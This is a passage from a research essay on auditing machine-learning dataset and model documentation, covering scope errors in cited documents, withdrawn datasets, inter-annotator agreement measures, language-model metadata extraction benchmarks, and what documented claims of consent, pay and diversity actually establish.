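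Two of the 16 improvements came from a paper about the wrong model, but removing them still leaves 14 against 7. Reading more documents can also reveal a decline in disclosure. None of the OLMo cards gives emissions figures, so an auditor who reads only the cards sees no change. The technical reports give 69.78 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for OLMo 1 and about 154 for OLMo 2, but no figure for OLMo 3.

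### A link is not enough

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether StarCoder's training data included code without a licence. StarCoder's page belongs to the account of BigCode, the project that built it, and BigCode's organization card discusses licensing. The link to the card works and BigCode wrote it, but the card covers two models. StarCoder was trained on The Stack, which contains only permissively licensed code. Its successor, StarCoder2, was trained on The Stack v2, which also includes code with no licence. The language model in ES-Trace selected the passage about The Stack v2 as its licensing evidence for StarCoder. An auditor who relied on that passage would wrongly conclude that StarCoder was trained on unlicensed code, even though the correct answer is in the same card.

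The auditor has to establish what a document describes and which release it covers, which Xu and colleagues call its scope binding and version binding. The auditor also has to do this for parts of a release that have different histories, as the language portions of a multilingual dataset may.

Other mismatches in the audit have different causes. The StarCoder2 paper gives emissions for the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters and leaves the estimate for the 15-billion version for later. The largest version still got a 5 for emissions because of its link to the paper. Two older Qwen cards link to repositories that have since been renamed and now describe Qwen3 models. These errors hardly affect the overall averages. Removing the StarCoder2 evidence lowers the L2 mean from 2.71 to 2.70. But StarCoder2 is one of only seven models with any evidence on emissions, and without it the emissions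 mean would fall from 1.35 to about 1.15. An audit of StarCoder2 alone would get the emissions finding entirely wrong.

An auditor can also stop following references too early. ES-Trace follows them for only one step. OLMo 1 links to Dolma, the text collection used for its main training, and Dolma's dataset card earns a 5 on consent. The later OLMo models list only their post-training datasets, and they score 0. Of six refined models that list any datasets, five leave out the main training data. Xu and colleagues could reach it for four of the five by following links to base models for one to three more steps. The fifth model's page lists the model as its own base. Seventeen of the 26 models list no datasets in their metadata, so an auditor has no structured path from those models to their data.

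Dataset makers can make it much easier to match documents to the data they describe. Gebru and colleagues already ask them to state, in the maintenance section of a datasheet, whether there is an erratum, how they will announce updates, and whether they will keep supporting older versions. Identifiers also help if they are precise enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists separate digital object identifiers for one frozen release of its data and for the whole series. An auditor who notes only the series identifier hasn't recorded which release the finding is about.

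*Hypergraphx-data* (2026), a repository of network data, gives each version a number, a log of changes and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash, so a user whose file produces the published hash knows that it is the intended version. The hash can't show that a datasheet describes that version unless the makers put the hash in the datasheet. Auditors can also record hashes of the documents they use, since publishers can edit a card at any time. Xu and colleagues fetched all of their documents on 27 August 2026 and recorded a hash for each.

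### When the documents disagree

An auditor who reads several documents needs a rule for combining their scores. ES-Trace takes the highest score that any document in the scope achieves. If a paper gives the hourly wage and the code repository doesn't mention pay, the evidence exists, and an average would penalise the publisher for having a repository. Because adding a document can never lower a score under this rule, the change from 1.77 to 2.82 had to be an increase, although its size could not be known in advance.

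Giving a model one score based on all its documents can hide contradictions between them. For Code Llama, a family of code models from Meta, the model card of the 34-billion-parameter version reports emissions of 65.3 tonnes, while the technical paper reports 228.55. Both figures are precise, so the model gets a 5. The discrepancy is probably harmless, since the card's total covers nine models and the paper's covers 12, because Meta updated the paper after releasing a larger version. But neither total is for the audited model alone, and a reader who sees only the 5 can't tell that the documents report different numbers.

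In a dataset audit, the same rule could hide a more serious problem, a conflict between documents. Suppose the paper on a speech dataset reproduces the consent form that every speaker signed, while the project website mentions that some recordings came from online videos. The paper would earn the top score for consent, and the website would not change that score. Xu and colleagues state that they measure the strongest available evidence, not its consistency. An auditor who needs both could keep the highest score and record conflicts separately. Someone would have to compare the documents to find those conflicts, which takes longer than scoring them one at a time.

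### Copies, subsets and withdrawn datasets

Once other people copy or modify a dataset, the documents and the data often no longer have the same publisher or a working link between them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cite three datasets of faces and people, or datasets and models derived from them. The makers of two of the three, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, had withdrawn them in April 2019. DukeMTMC consisted of video footage from the campus of Duke University, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M had about 10 million images of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary people.

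Papers continued to use DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after their withdrawal. In a sample covering a fifth of the relevant papers, DukeMTMC and its derivatives were used 73 times in 2020, 72 of them through derivatives. MS-Celeb-1M was used 54 times: 11 in its original form, 17 through derived datasets and 26 through models already trained on it. Some of this research may have begun before the withdrawal.

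The documents survived less well than the data. The websites for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC lost their content, including the official copies of the licences. MS-Celeb-1M's licence had prohibited commercial use and any redistribution, but only four of seven derived datasets and three of 21 repositories with trained models still carried a non-commercial restriction. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's ethics guidelines by recording outdoors rather than indoors and releasing the data without protections. An auditor could not have reached this apology by following links from the dataset's website.

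Even identifying the dataset can be difficult. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng and colleagues couldn't determine which dataset a paper had used. One paper whose dataset they did identify names DukeMTMC and cites its original publication, but reports 16,522 training images of 702 people, which are the figures for a derivative called DukeMTMC-ReID. Another used "a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M" without specifying which of several. An auditor who relied on either citation alone would consult the wrong documentation.

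A parent dataset's documentation is still relevant to a derivative, but only for some properties. If every speaker in a dataset consented, so did every speaker in a subset of it, but the subset may have a different proportion of women. Information about pay covers the original data workers, not those who added labels later. Consent may not extend to a new purpose. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives and found that 21 enabled a new application that could raise ethical concerns. The scope of an audit of a derived dataset should therefore include the parent's documents and a record of what changed.

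That requires knowing the parent dataset. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) starts from 83 post-training datasets and uses papers and repository pages to work out how each relates to earlier ones. It distinguishes data included unchanged, data combined from several sources, and new examples that a language model generated from old ones. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) is stricter and marks a dataset as derived only if the dataset's paper or repository explicitly says so. This prevents speculative links, but the "original" category then includes datasets whose makers didn't mention where the material came from. TEDI has an indicator for whether a dataset complies with upstream licences, but the answer is hard to interpret without knowing the upstream sources.

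Copies of a medical image dataset can far outnumber the original. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) looked for versions of the ISIC collection of skin images, whose originals take up 38 gigabytes. On Kaggle alone they found 640 related datasets, totalling 2.35 terabytes, and several versions with about 13,000 downloads gave no source or no licence. An auditor who reads one of those pages won't find that information there, although the original collection has a website, licences and papers. Third-party pages can also add false information. PapersWithCode listed a Creative Commons licence for DRIVE, a medical imaging dataset, but its creators told Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues that they had released it without specifying any licence.

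Later work on withdrawn datasets found much the same as Peng and colleagues. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or partly removed. For three, including DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset's website didn't explain the removal. Only the makers of Tiny Images, which contained offensive labels, asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image datasets based on Tiny Images, remained active. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that researchers had also used MS-Celeb-1M to build new datasets for testing fairness.

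By contrast, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the search relied on Google queries for the dataset's name plus the word "GitHub", so it could easily have missed projects.

Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard report for each withdrawal, permanent identifiers and a central directory where anyone could check a dataset's status. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that government agencies or industry groups keep such directories for benchmarks, partly because some benchmarks have no developers left to issue a notice.

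In 2026 an auditor could still not count on finding a notice explaining why a dataset had been removed. In July, Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) described a collection of face photographs that researchers had used to train models to detect strokes. It included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. The statistician Adrian Barnett traced four of the images to a paper in a Canadian dental journal. Several of them appear to show a minor, and Barnett said the paper's authors had her consent but had not anticipated that the image would spread across the internet. So documentation of consent existed, but for a different use and under a different title. Kaggle removed the collection after the journal complained about copyright, and its page now returns an error with no reason given. At least two papers published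 in 2026 had used the collection.

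## Whether different readers give the same answer

Two auditors can read the same documents and give different answers, for instance on whether the word "volunteers" counts as a mention of consent. If this happens often, the results depend on who read the documents, and a second audit with the same questions could rank the datasets differently. Researchers measure how often it happens by having two or more people independently answer the questions for the same documents, then comparing their answers. They can also test a language model by comparing its answers with a person's.

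### How to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which two readers match. It is easy to understand but ignores luck. Two people who tossed coins instead of reading would match about half the time. Researchers therefore often add a measure that corrects for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula but estimate chance agreement differently. For a yes/no question:

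- **Cohen's kappa:** chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the shares of "yes" answers that the two readers gave.
- **Gwet's AC1:** chance agreement = 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of a and b.

Suppose two readers code 100 documents for consent, which few of the documents mention.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 2 | 4 |
| Reader A: no | 4 | 90 |

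The two readers agree on 92 of the 100 documents. Each said "yes" to 6%, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which looks poor. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, which gives (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91, which looks excellent.

This happens because "yes" is rare. Two people giving a few "yes" answers at random would still match on most documents, so kappa counts most of the agreement as chance. AC1's estimate of chance agreement instead shrinks as one answer becomes rare. If the readers had agreed on "yes" for 46 documents and on "no" for 46, with the same eight disagreements, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84.

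Auditors can't use AC1 alone to detect a reader who never finds anything, which is the failure they should worry about most for rare properties such as consent or pay. Suppose a third reader enters "no" for all 100 documents without opening any. That reader agrees with reader A on 94 documents, more than reader B did, which gives an AC1 of 0.94 and a kappa of 0. Kappa has a different weakness here because it depends on very few documents. If reader B had said "yes" to one more of the documents that reader A had marked "yes", kappa would be 0.42.

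The counts in the table are more useful than either statistic. Between them, the readers found mentions of consent in ten documents, but they agreed on only two of these. Each would still report that 6% of the datasets mention consent, so the percentage looks reproducible even though the readers mostly identified different datasets.

Auditors should therefore publish the four counts for each indicator, along with the number of coders, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements. Anyone can then calculate agreement separately for each answer. In the example, it is 33% for "yes" (4 of the 12 "yes" answers belong to matching pairs) and 96% for "no". Auditors could also report the finding as a range, from the 2% of documents in which both readers found consent to the 10% in which at least one did.

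### Agreement in two audits

Hutiri and colleagues report no agreement figure for their own coding of 114 datasets, although TEDI includes a question on whether a dataset's makers mention inter-annotator agreement. The researchers worded TEDI's questions so that coders would interpret them consistently, but they leave the study of how auditors can get consistent results with the scheme to future work.

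Without a figure for agreement between coders, we can't tell how much TEDI's percentages would change with different coders. Only about a dozen of the datasets are crowdsourced, so one different answer would shift a result for that group by roughly eight points. Small errors could also be magnified because one "yes" is enough for a whole category. If a coder wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions at random, about 17% of the datasets with nothing on consent would still get a "yes" for that category. Scraped datasets score close to zero on consent, which suggests that wrong "yes" answers were rare, but coders could still have missed mentions of consent.

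Another audit does report agreement, and it is almost perfect. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, assessed the public documentation of 16 resources: 11 text benchmarks and five collections of images with captions. They used six criteria:

- who produced the content
- which users or settings the results should apply to
- who annotated the data
- which conventions for spelling, dates and units the resource follows
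- how the scoring treats valid alternative answers
- what metadata would let a reader trace sources and places

Each criterion scores 0 if the documentation doesn't cover it and 1 if it mentions it. A score of 2 requires something the reader can inspect, such as a metadata field, an annotation protocol or a scoring rule.

Two doctoral students, one of them an author of the paper, first agreed on how to interpret the rubric and then scored all 16 resources independently. They differed on one of 96 decisions, which gives 99.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.984. They disagreed over whether the published image addresses in CC12M, a collection of captioned images, were enough for a 2 on metadata. The final score was 2.

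These figures are a little less impressive on closer inspection. Kappa is undefined for two of the six criteria because both students gave all 16 resources a 2 for who produced the content and a 1 for the intended users, which makes chance agreement 1 and the formula zero divided by zero. Those two criteria make up a third of the 96 decisions, and they can't show whether the students would have told good documentation from bad. On the other four criteria, the students still matched on 63 of 64 decisions, which is very good.

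The preparation probably explains much of this. Two people who have discussed a rubric can apply it the same way, but someone who has only the printed version may apply it differently. Nayeem and Rafiei's top score is also easier to apply than the grades that readers of Bhardwaj and colleagues' rubric disagreed on, because the coder has to point to something concrete.

However, the rubric does little to distinguish the 16 resources, which all score between 5 and 7 out of 12. Nine mention annotators, but none gives details about them that a reader could inspect.

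### Which questions readers disagree on

*CroissantMiner*, from October 2026, describes a much larger exercise, which shows that agreement between readers varies with the question. The paper presents a benchmark for software that reads a dataset's paper and fills in its Croissant metadata.

The benchmark has 30 fields for each of 602 papers, mostly on popular Hugging Face datasets. Ten are core fields, such as the name and licence, and 20 concern responsible AI, such as collection methods, annotators and known biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, first filled in every field for every paper. Twenty-two unpaid annotators, eight of them co-authors, then compared the model's answers for 102 of the papers with the papers themselves and rated each answer correct, partially correct or not correct. They did not review the answers for the other 500 papers.

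With 30 fields for each of 102 papers, there were 3,060 answers to rate. Each got at least three ratings, for a total of 9,595. A majority vote settled 95% of the answers, and two of the researchers decided the rest. The ratings used a three-level scale because annotators in a pilot could choose only true or false and had no way to record an answer that was partly right.

The researchers describe agreement as high overall, with unanimous ratings for 61.5% of the answers. But 83.4% of all ratings were "correct", and three people choosing "correct" at random at that rate would be unanimous on about 58% of answers (0.834³). The overall figure is therefore weak evidence that the annotators noticed the same mistakes. The results for individual fields are more informative.

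| Field | What it covers | Checked papers that document it | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live dataset | Whether the makers keep updating it | 100% | 0.96 |
| Imputation | How the makers filled in missing values | 4% | 0.93 |
| Preprocessing | Cleaning and formatting | 94% | 0.46 |
| Annotation analysis | How good the annotations are | 67% | 0.45 |
| Publisher | Who published the dataset | 80% | −0.09 |

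Annotators readily agree when a paper contains nothing about a topic such as imputation, because there is little to interpret. When a paper does describe its preprocessing, they have to decide which steps count, how much detail a complete answer needs, and whether a sentence belongs under preprocessing or another field. The relevant facts may also be spread over several sections, so one annotator may find all of them and another only half.

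The negative figure for "publisher" has a different cause. Some annotators took the publisher to be the site that hosts the dataset, others the conference or journal, and others the authors' institution. All three interpretations are reasonable, so more careful reading would not help. The schema's writers need to specify which one they mean.

The two highest agreement figures may be misleading. Annotators had to decide for every paper whether the dataset was live, even if the paper didn't discuss it. In the 500 unchecked papers, the model filled in that field only 8% of the time, so the agreement probably comes largely from the instruction to annotators. For imputation, an annotator who approved every blank without searching the paper would also have scored well, like the reader in the earlier example who always enters "no".

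Much of the information needed for an ethics audit is in fields that require interpretation. Of the 102 checked papers, 74% discuss biases, 43% describe the annotators and 30% cover sensitive information. In these papers, 35.6% of the responsible-AI answers are blank, compared with 11.9% of the core answers. Across all 602 papers, the average paper documents 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64%.

Licences are an exception among the core fields, since only 24% of the checked papers mention one. The benchmark leaves out download pages, where Rondina and colleagues found licence information for most datasets.

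### Language models as readers

The researchers tested 24 extraction systems on 88 of the 102 papers and set aside the other 14 for development. On each responsible-AI field, a system gets 1 for a fully correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for inventing an answer or missing one that the paper contains. Fields that it correctly leaves blank don't count. The composite score averages all 30 fields, so it is not the share of correct answers.

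The best system scored 0.709. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper once and answering all the questions together. Claude Opus 4.7 came close, with 0.699. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also tried four "agentic" designs, which divide the work into several steps or calls to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

| Design | How it works | Composite score | Documented responsible-AI fields left blank |
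|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Reads the whole paper and answers everything at once | 0.709 | 2.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses its next step and tool as it goes | 0.652 | 13.4% |
| Parallel specialists | Makes five calls, each for its own group of fields | 0.647 | 10.9% |
| Triage and critique | Plans, extracts, then checks its answers | 0.624 | 14.8% |
| Locator-extractor | Picks out passages, then reads only those | 0.566 | 12.9% |

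The single pass also beat all four designs with the two other models the researchers tried, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the same model, the agentic designs cost 1.2 to 7.8 times as much per paper as the single pass.

When several calls share the work, information can be recorded in one field but missed in another. In the paper on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions. The specialist call for annotator demographics left its field blank, while other specialist calls found the students and entered them under data collection and annotation. The triage design has a different problem. The model is instructed to fill in a field only when the paper discusses it explicitly, and a later step deletes long answers whose supporting quotation it can't find. This prevents some invented answers, but the design also wrongly left the most fields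 blank.

Wrongly leaving an answer blank is a serious error in an audit because it looks the same as a real gap in the documentation. If a tool misses 11% to 15% of documented facts, the auditor could criticise dataset makers for omitting information they had published. Cautious instructions suit an auditor much less than someone drafting metadata, who wants no unsupported claims in the file.

The opposite error, supplying an answer that the paper doesn't contain, also occurs. Only two of the 88 test papers describe imputation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.12 on that field. Those two papers alone would give a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the model must also have supplied answers for papers that don't describe imputation.

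Annotators flagged a problem in 1,592 ratings of the original answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these ratings, 43.0% concerned incomplete answers, 19.5% information in the wrong field, and 9.7% invented content. It is fairly encouraging for yes/no coding that incomplete answers were the most common problem, since an incomplete answer about pay still leads to the right "yes" on whether the paper mentions pay. Information in the wrong field is worse, because it can produce a wrong "no" for one indicator and a wrong "yes" for another.

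The scores are somewhat uncertain. Another language model, GLM-5, graded the 20 responsible-AI fields. In a test on 200 answers that included extra difficult cases, it matched the human verdict 71.5% of the time, while two people grading independently matched each other 72.0% of the time. GLM-5 was more lenient than the humans in 45 of the 57 cases where they differed, so the published scores may be slightly too high. Agreement also depends on the grading instructions and reference answers. On an earlier set of 60 answers, GLM-5's kappa with the human ratings fell from 0.890 to 0.708 after the researchers revised the instructions and corrected the reference answers.

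### When a model answers first

A model wrote the first version of the reference answers in *CroissantMiner*. People who check a plausible answer may accept it even if they would have written a different one, an effect known as anchoring. To test for this, the researchers repeated the whole procedure on ten papers, with the same rating scale and three raters per answer, but started from GPT-5.4's answers.

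On these ten papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.673 against the original references and 0.930 against the references that had started from its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The other systems' scores shifted by only 0.026 on average, and their ranking hardly changed. So the comparison between single-pass and agentic systems seems sound, and the researchers left Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of the ranking.

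The result is more troubling for auditors because people checked both sets of references against the same papers, yet each set ended up resembling the model that had answered first. Part of the difference may be harmless, since two answers with different details can both be acceptable. But a person's check of a model's answer is clearly weaker than a person's independent answer. An audit team that drafts its answers with a model should have someone code a sample of documents without seeing the draft, as the students did in Xu and colleagues' ES-Trace audit. In that audit, the model agreed with the students less often than the students agreed with each other.

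### Coding thousands of papers

Researchers were testing automated coding well before these models existed. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, tested GPT-3.5 and Flan-UL2, an open model, on 12 data papers, which are articles written mainly to describe a dataset. At least two of the researchers described each dataset by hand and settled any conflicts in meetings. GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time and Flan-UL2 69%, including when they correctly reported that something was missing.

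GPT-3.5 identified the dataset's licence correctly for one paper out of 12. The articles contained little about the dataset's licence but did include their own, and the models gave that instead. An auditor could easily overlook such an error, because the answer is a real licence from the right document. Licences were still difficult in the 2026 benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.42 on them.

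In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (2024), Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot applied the method to 4,041 data papers from two scientific journals. Coding them by hand would have taken about 4,000 hours at the rate of one hour per dataset that Bhardwaj and colleagues needed. Only 8% of the papers discuss the limits on how far their data generalises, and 12% of those about people discuss social concerns such as bias and privacy. The corresponding figures for 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track are 65% and 58%.

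An earlier version of the study, *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024), reports that in the test on 12 papers the method was about 88% accurate for questions about uses, 70% for collection and 81% for annotation. A 12% error rate on questions about uses could distort a finding as low as 8%. If the method detected 80% of the real mentions and wrongly reported one in 5% of the remaining papers, the true share would be about 4%. With the same detection rate and no false reports, it would be about 10%. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 8% and 65%, so the comparison with NeurIPS is more reliable than the 8% figure itself.

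Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that the method had coded several papers as describing the people who collected the data when the papers actually described the people the data was about. The share of papers coded as describing the annotators also fell from 9.88% in the earlier version of the study to 3.56% in the later one, although both versions cover 4,041 papers. The researchers warn against treating the extracted answers as the truth and recommend using them only to study trends.

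*Datasheets Aren't Enough* also used a language model for part of its coding. According to *CroissantMiner*, MOLE, which extracts more than 30 attributes in a different format, scored 67% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

Several readers can agree and still misread a document. After the majority votes, the *CroissantMiner* researchers rechecked the reference answers and changed 191 of the 3,060 (about 6%), across 78 of the 102 papers. Most of those answers had already been decided by a vote of at least three people.

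Readers can also understand a document correctly and agree on a false answer because the document is wrong. If a paper states that every speaker consented, careful coders will all enter "yes", even if the dataset's makers never asked the speakers. Adding more coders would test only whether the sentence is clear, not whether the speakers consented.

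## What a positive answer shows

Even if every coder has read the right documents and entered "yes" for consent, a reader who sees that "yes" in a table of results could take it to mean four different things.

| What "yes" may mean | What the document might contain | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The makers mention the topic | "Asking every speaker for consent was not feasible." | They considered consent |
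| They assert the practice | "All speakers gave informed consent." | They claim to have obtained it |
| They support the assertion | The same claim, plus the consent form and the ethics board's approval number | What speakers read, and whom an auditor can ask |
| The practice meets an ethical or legal standard | No sentence can establish this | – |

Only the last meaning is a verdict on the dataset. To reach it, an auditor has to choose a standard and judge the facts against it. Coding with TEDI or ES-Trace's five questions involves neither step. But the meanings are easy to confuse. For example, Hutiri and colleagues conclude that many popular datasets "do not meet minimum ethical standards", although their coding recorded only what the documents mention.

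Positive answers vary in how well they are supported. A blank consent form shows what the makers asked people to sign, and a signed one shows that somebody signed it, but neither shows that the person understood it or felt free to refuse. TEDI's top answer, "yes with evidence or justification", also covers material that isn't evidence. If the makers explain why they paid by the task rather than by the hour, they have given a reason for the practice but nothing the reader can check.

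*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset with 27 others that show people and reports that only four of those mention consent. A coder checking for a mention of consent would enter "yes" for CCv2 (videos), the Chicago Face Database and Dollar Street, which are three of the four. The first two give no details of how their makers obtained consent. Dollar Street does, but its makers didn't list AI development among the purposes, and nothing indicates that people agreed to the processing of their biometric data.

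### True statements that settle little

An honest team could write any of the following five statements, and an auditor could answer "yes" on the basis of each. The important question is how much each "yes" shows.

LibriVox volunteers record audiobooks of public-domain books and put the recordings in the public domain. Speech datasets built from these recordings include Libri-Light, with 62,200 hours of audio, and LJSpeech, a standard speech-synthesis dataset with about 24 hours from a single reader. The documents support the claims that the readers took part willingly and that anyone may reuse the recordings. They don't show that a reader who wanted to make a novel available also agreed to help build synthetic voices. To find out, an auditor would need to learn what LibriVox told volunteers about reuse when they recorded, or ask the readers.

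**All the videos have an open licence.** This answer supports a "yes" for licensing if the uploader owned the rights. It is much weaker evidence of consent, because the person who uploads a video is often not the only person in it. Xiang and colleagues note that many dataset developers wrongly assume a Creative Commons licence resolves privacy concerns. An auditor would still need to know whether the people on screen agreed, and what they agreed to.

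**The annotators received fair pay.** This shows that the makers paid something and consider it fair. Even a stated amount may not help much. The Chicago Face Database paid participants $20, which would be $40 an hour for a half-hour session but $5 an hour for a four-hour one. An auditor also needs to know the country, the hours (including unpaid training) and the deductions. TEDI has separate questions about transaction fees and the minimum workers must earn before they can withdraw any money.

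**The ethics board found the project exempt.** An exemption usually means the project belongs to a low-risk category that the rules excuse from full review, such as some research on existing public records. It is evidence that someone applied a rule to a description of the project, but not that a board examined and approved the consent process. Some researchers mention ethics boards without having had their own project reviewed. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, which uses two existing collections of chest X-rays, states that using this de-identified data requires no additional board approval. A coder could easily mistake that for a statement about how hospitals collected the X-rays. The board's letter and the description the team submitted would settle most of these questions.

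**Users consented through the terms of service.** This answer shows that account holders accepted some terms, and the auditor needs the version in force when they uploaded their material. That version may well show that the dataset's makers lacked valid consent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific and freely given, which would be hard to reconcile with terms that never mention model training or that users must accept in full to keep their accounts. People who appear in someone else's upload may never have accepted any terms.

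### What "diverse" means

Consent has established definitions in law and research ethics, but makers also claim qualities that have no agreed definition, and then it can be unclear what a "yes" means. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for diversity in *Position*. They searched papers from leading conferences up to September 2022 for image and text datasets that the makers presented as more diverse or less biased, and selected 135 at random.

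Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. Of 21 datasets recorded in real-world settings, 13 lacked information on who made the recordings, where and when. About three quarters of the papers didn't discuss the drawbacks of the collection method. Almost half relied on tests of a model's performance as evidence of diversity, but performance can also improve because the model has learned a shortcut.

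Datasets also used the same word for very different things. Several claim diverse weather, but MOTSynth has nine weather categories and JHU-Crowd has three. JHU-Crowd also argues that its large number of images increases diversity. Zhao and colleagues rightly reject this as a general rule, since a million photographs could all come from one city.

These results may be a little too harsh. Zhao and colleagues based their table of the datasets on only the body of each paper, so a definition in an appendix or a datasheet wouldn't count. They could also sort all but four of the datasets into a category, such as variety of content, sources or people. The term therefore usually seems to have a meaning, but one too loose to test.

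Their remedy comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Applied to a dataset, it has four steps:

1. Define the concept. "Geographic diversity" could mean variety in the countries where people took the photographs.
2. Choose something observable to stand for it, such as the share of images from each country.
3. Test reliability, meaning whether the same procedure gives the same result again. A team that scraped its data could repeat the scrape and compare.
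4. Test validity, meaning whether the result captures the concept. Different measures of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and measures of unrelated concepts should not move together (discriminant validity).

VQA, a dataset of questions about images, illustrates a failure of discriminant validity. Its makers wanted varied questions, but the type of question is tied to the answer. A model that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a ..." can be right much of the time without using the image.

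Good documentation doesn't remove all these doubts. Zhao and colleagues chose Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million images, as their case study because its datasheet is clear. Its makers claim better geographic diversity than earlier datasets and explain how they measured it. But they inferred the country from each image's caption, using software that can confuse the country of Georgia with the US state. They also didn't publish the instructions to photographers, so readers can't tell whether the variety of objects was deliberate or a by-product of the dataset's size.

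*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that it is not always clear which definition of diversity a paper uses.

Auditors can apply the same reasoning to their own questions, because "Does the document mention that consent is voluntary?" also measures something unobserved. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) describes a useful test called concurrent validity, which checks whether a measure separates groups already known to differ. An auditor could try the consent question on datasets whose consent practices investigators have independently established, some good and some bad, and see whether those with good practices get more "yes" answers. The informal interviews that Hutiri and colleagues used to check their indicators are a much weaker test.

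### What stronger support looks like

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) comes with far more support than most datasets. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas and is designed to test image software for bias. Xiang and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2025.

The paper gives details that help an auditor assess whether consent was informed and voluntary. It names the ethics board that approved the study and gives the study number, so an auditor could ask the board about it. Everyone pictured had to sign a consent form designed to comply with the GDPR. Participants had to pass a short English test, because they needed English to understand the forms. Sony AI also told the vendors who recruited them not to pay for referrals or help people through the sign-up, in case anyone felt pressured or rushed.

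The checks on the vendors' work are even more informative. The vendors delivered 28,703 images, and the team rejected 5,855 (20%) because of problems with consent or copyright forms. A team that relied on the vendors' assurances could have bought the same images and written in good faith that everyone had consented.

Even a valid form doesn't prove that the person who signed it is the person in the photograph. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images that looked suspicious for this reason. They then searched online for the pictures of a random sample of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, and found and removed 14 people, or 3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. At the same rate, searching for the other 1,617 people would have turned up about 57 more, or somewhere between 29 and 84. Some of the people found this way may have posted their own photographs, but the search can't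 detect someone who submitted a relative's private pictures.

The dataset's other documents vary in how much of this doubt they convey. Sony AI's home page, *What is FHIBE?*, describes the images as "all provided directly by the individuals depicted", so a coder who read only that page would have no reason to hesitate. Hutiri and Hoag, in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, concede that "bad actors" may have submitted images scraped from the web.

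Hutiri and Hoag explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony AI stores the signed forms securely and will not release them. This protects the people who signed, but readers have to trust the makers that the forms exist and are in order. The makers also rely on participants to report their age and pronouns truthfully.

FHIBE's pay rule specifies most of what "fair pay" leaves vague. Vendors had to pay at least the legal minimum wage in the worker's country and report the hourly rate, how they had set it, how many hours they would pay for, and when they would tell workers. Xiang and colleagues compared the reported rates with international wage statistics. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, but that multiple depends on an estimate of how long the work took. If it took twice as long, the multiple would be six. The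 median also doesn't show how much the lowest-paid participants earned, and only payment records or the workers themselves could confirm what anyone received.

Good pay may even have made consent harder to guarantee. Vendors offered more for groups that were difficult to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit photographs of them. The images the team removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people. A scheme that codes pay and consent separately would not record this connection.

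Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and the makers promise to remove their images and replace them where possible. Copies that users have downloaded are harder to control, as with DukeMTMC. In October 2026, when FHIBE moved to another host, Sony's *Fair Human-centric Image Benchmark Website Terms of Use* ended the earlier licence and required users to delete their old copies. Sony has a legal claim against anyone who keeps one, but it depends on users to delete them.

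The makers also measured diversity instead of only claiming it. The datasheet begins by calling FHIBE "demographically balanced", but later reports that younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented. For visual variety, Xiang and colleagues used the Vendi score:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

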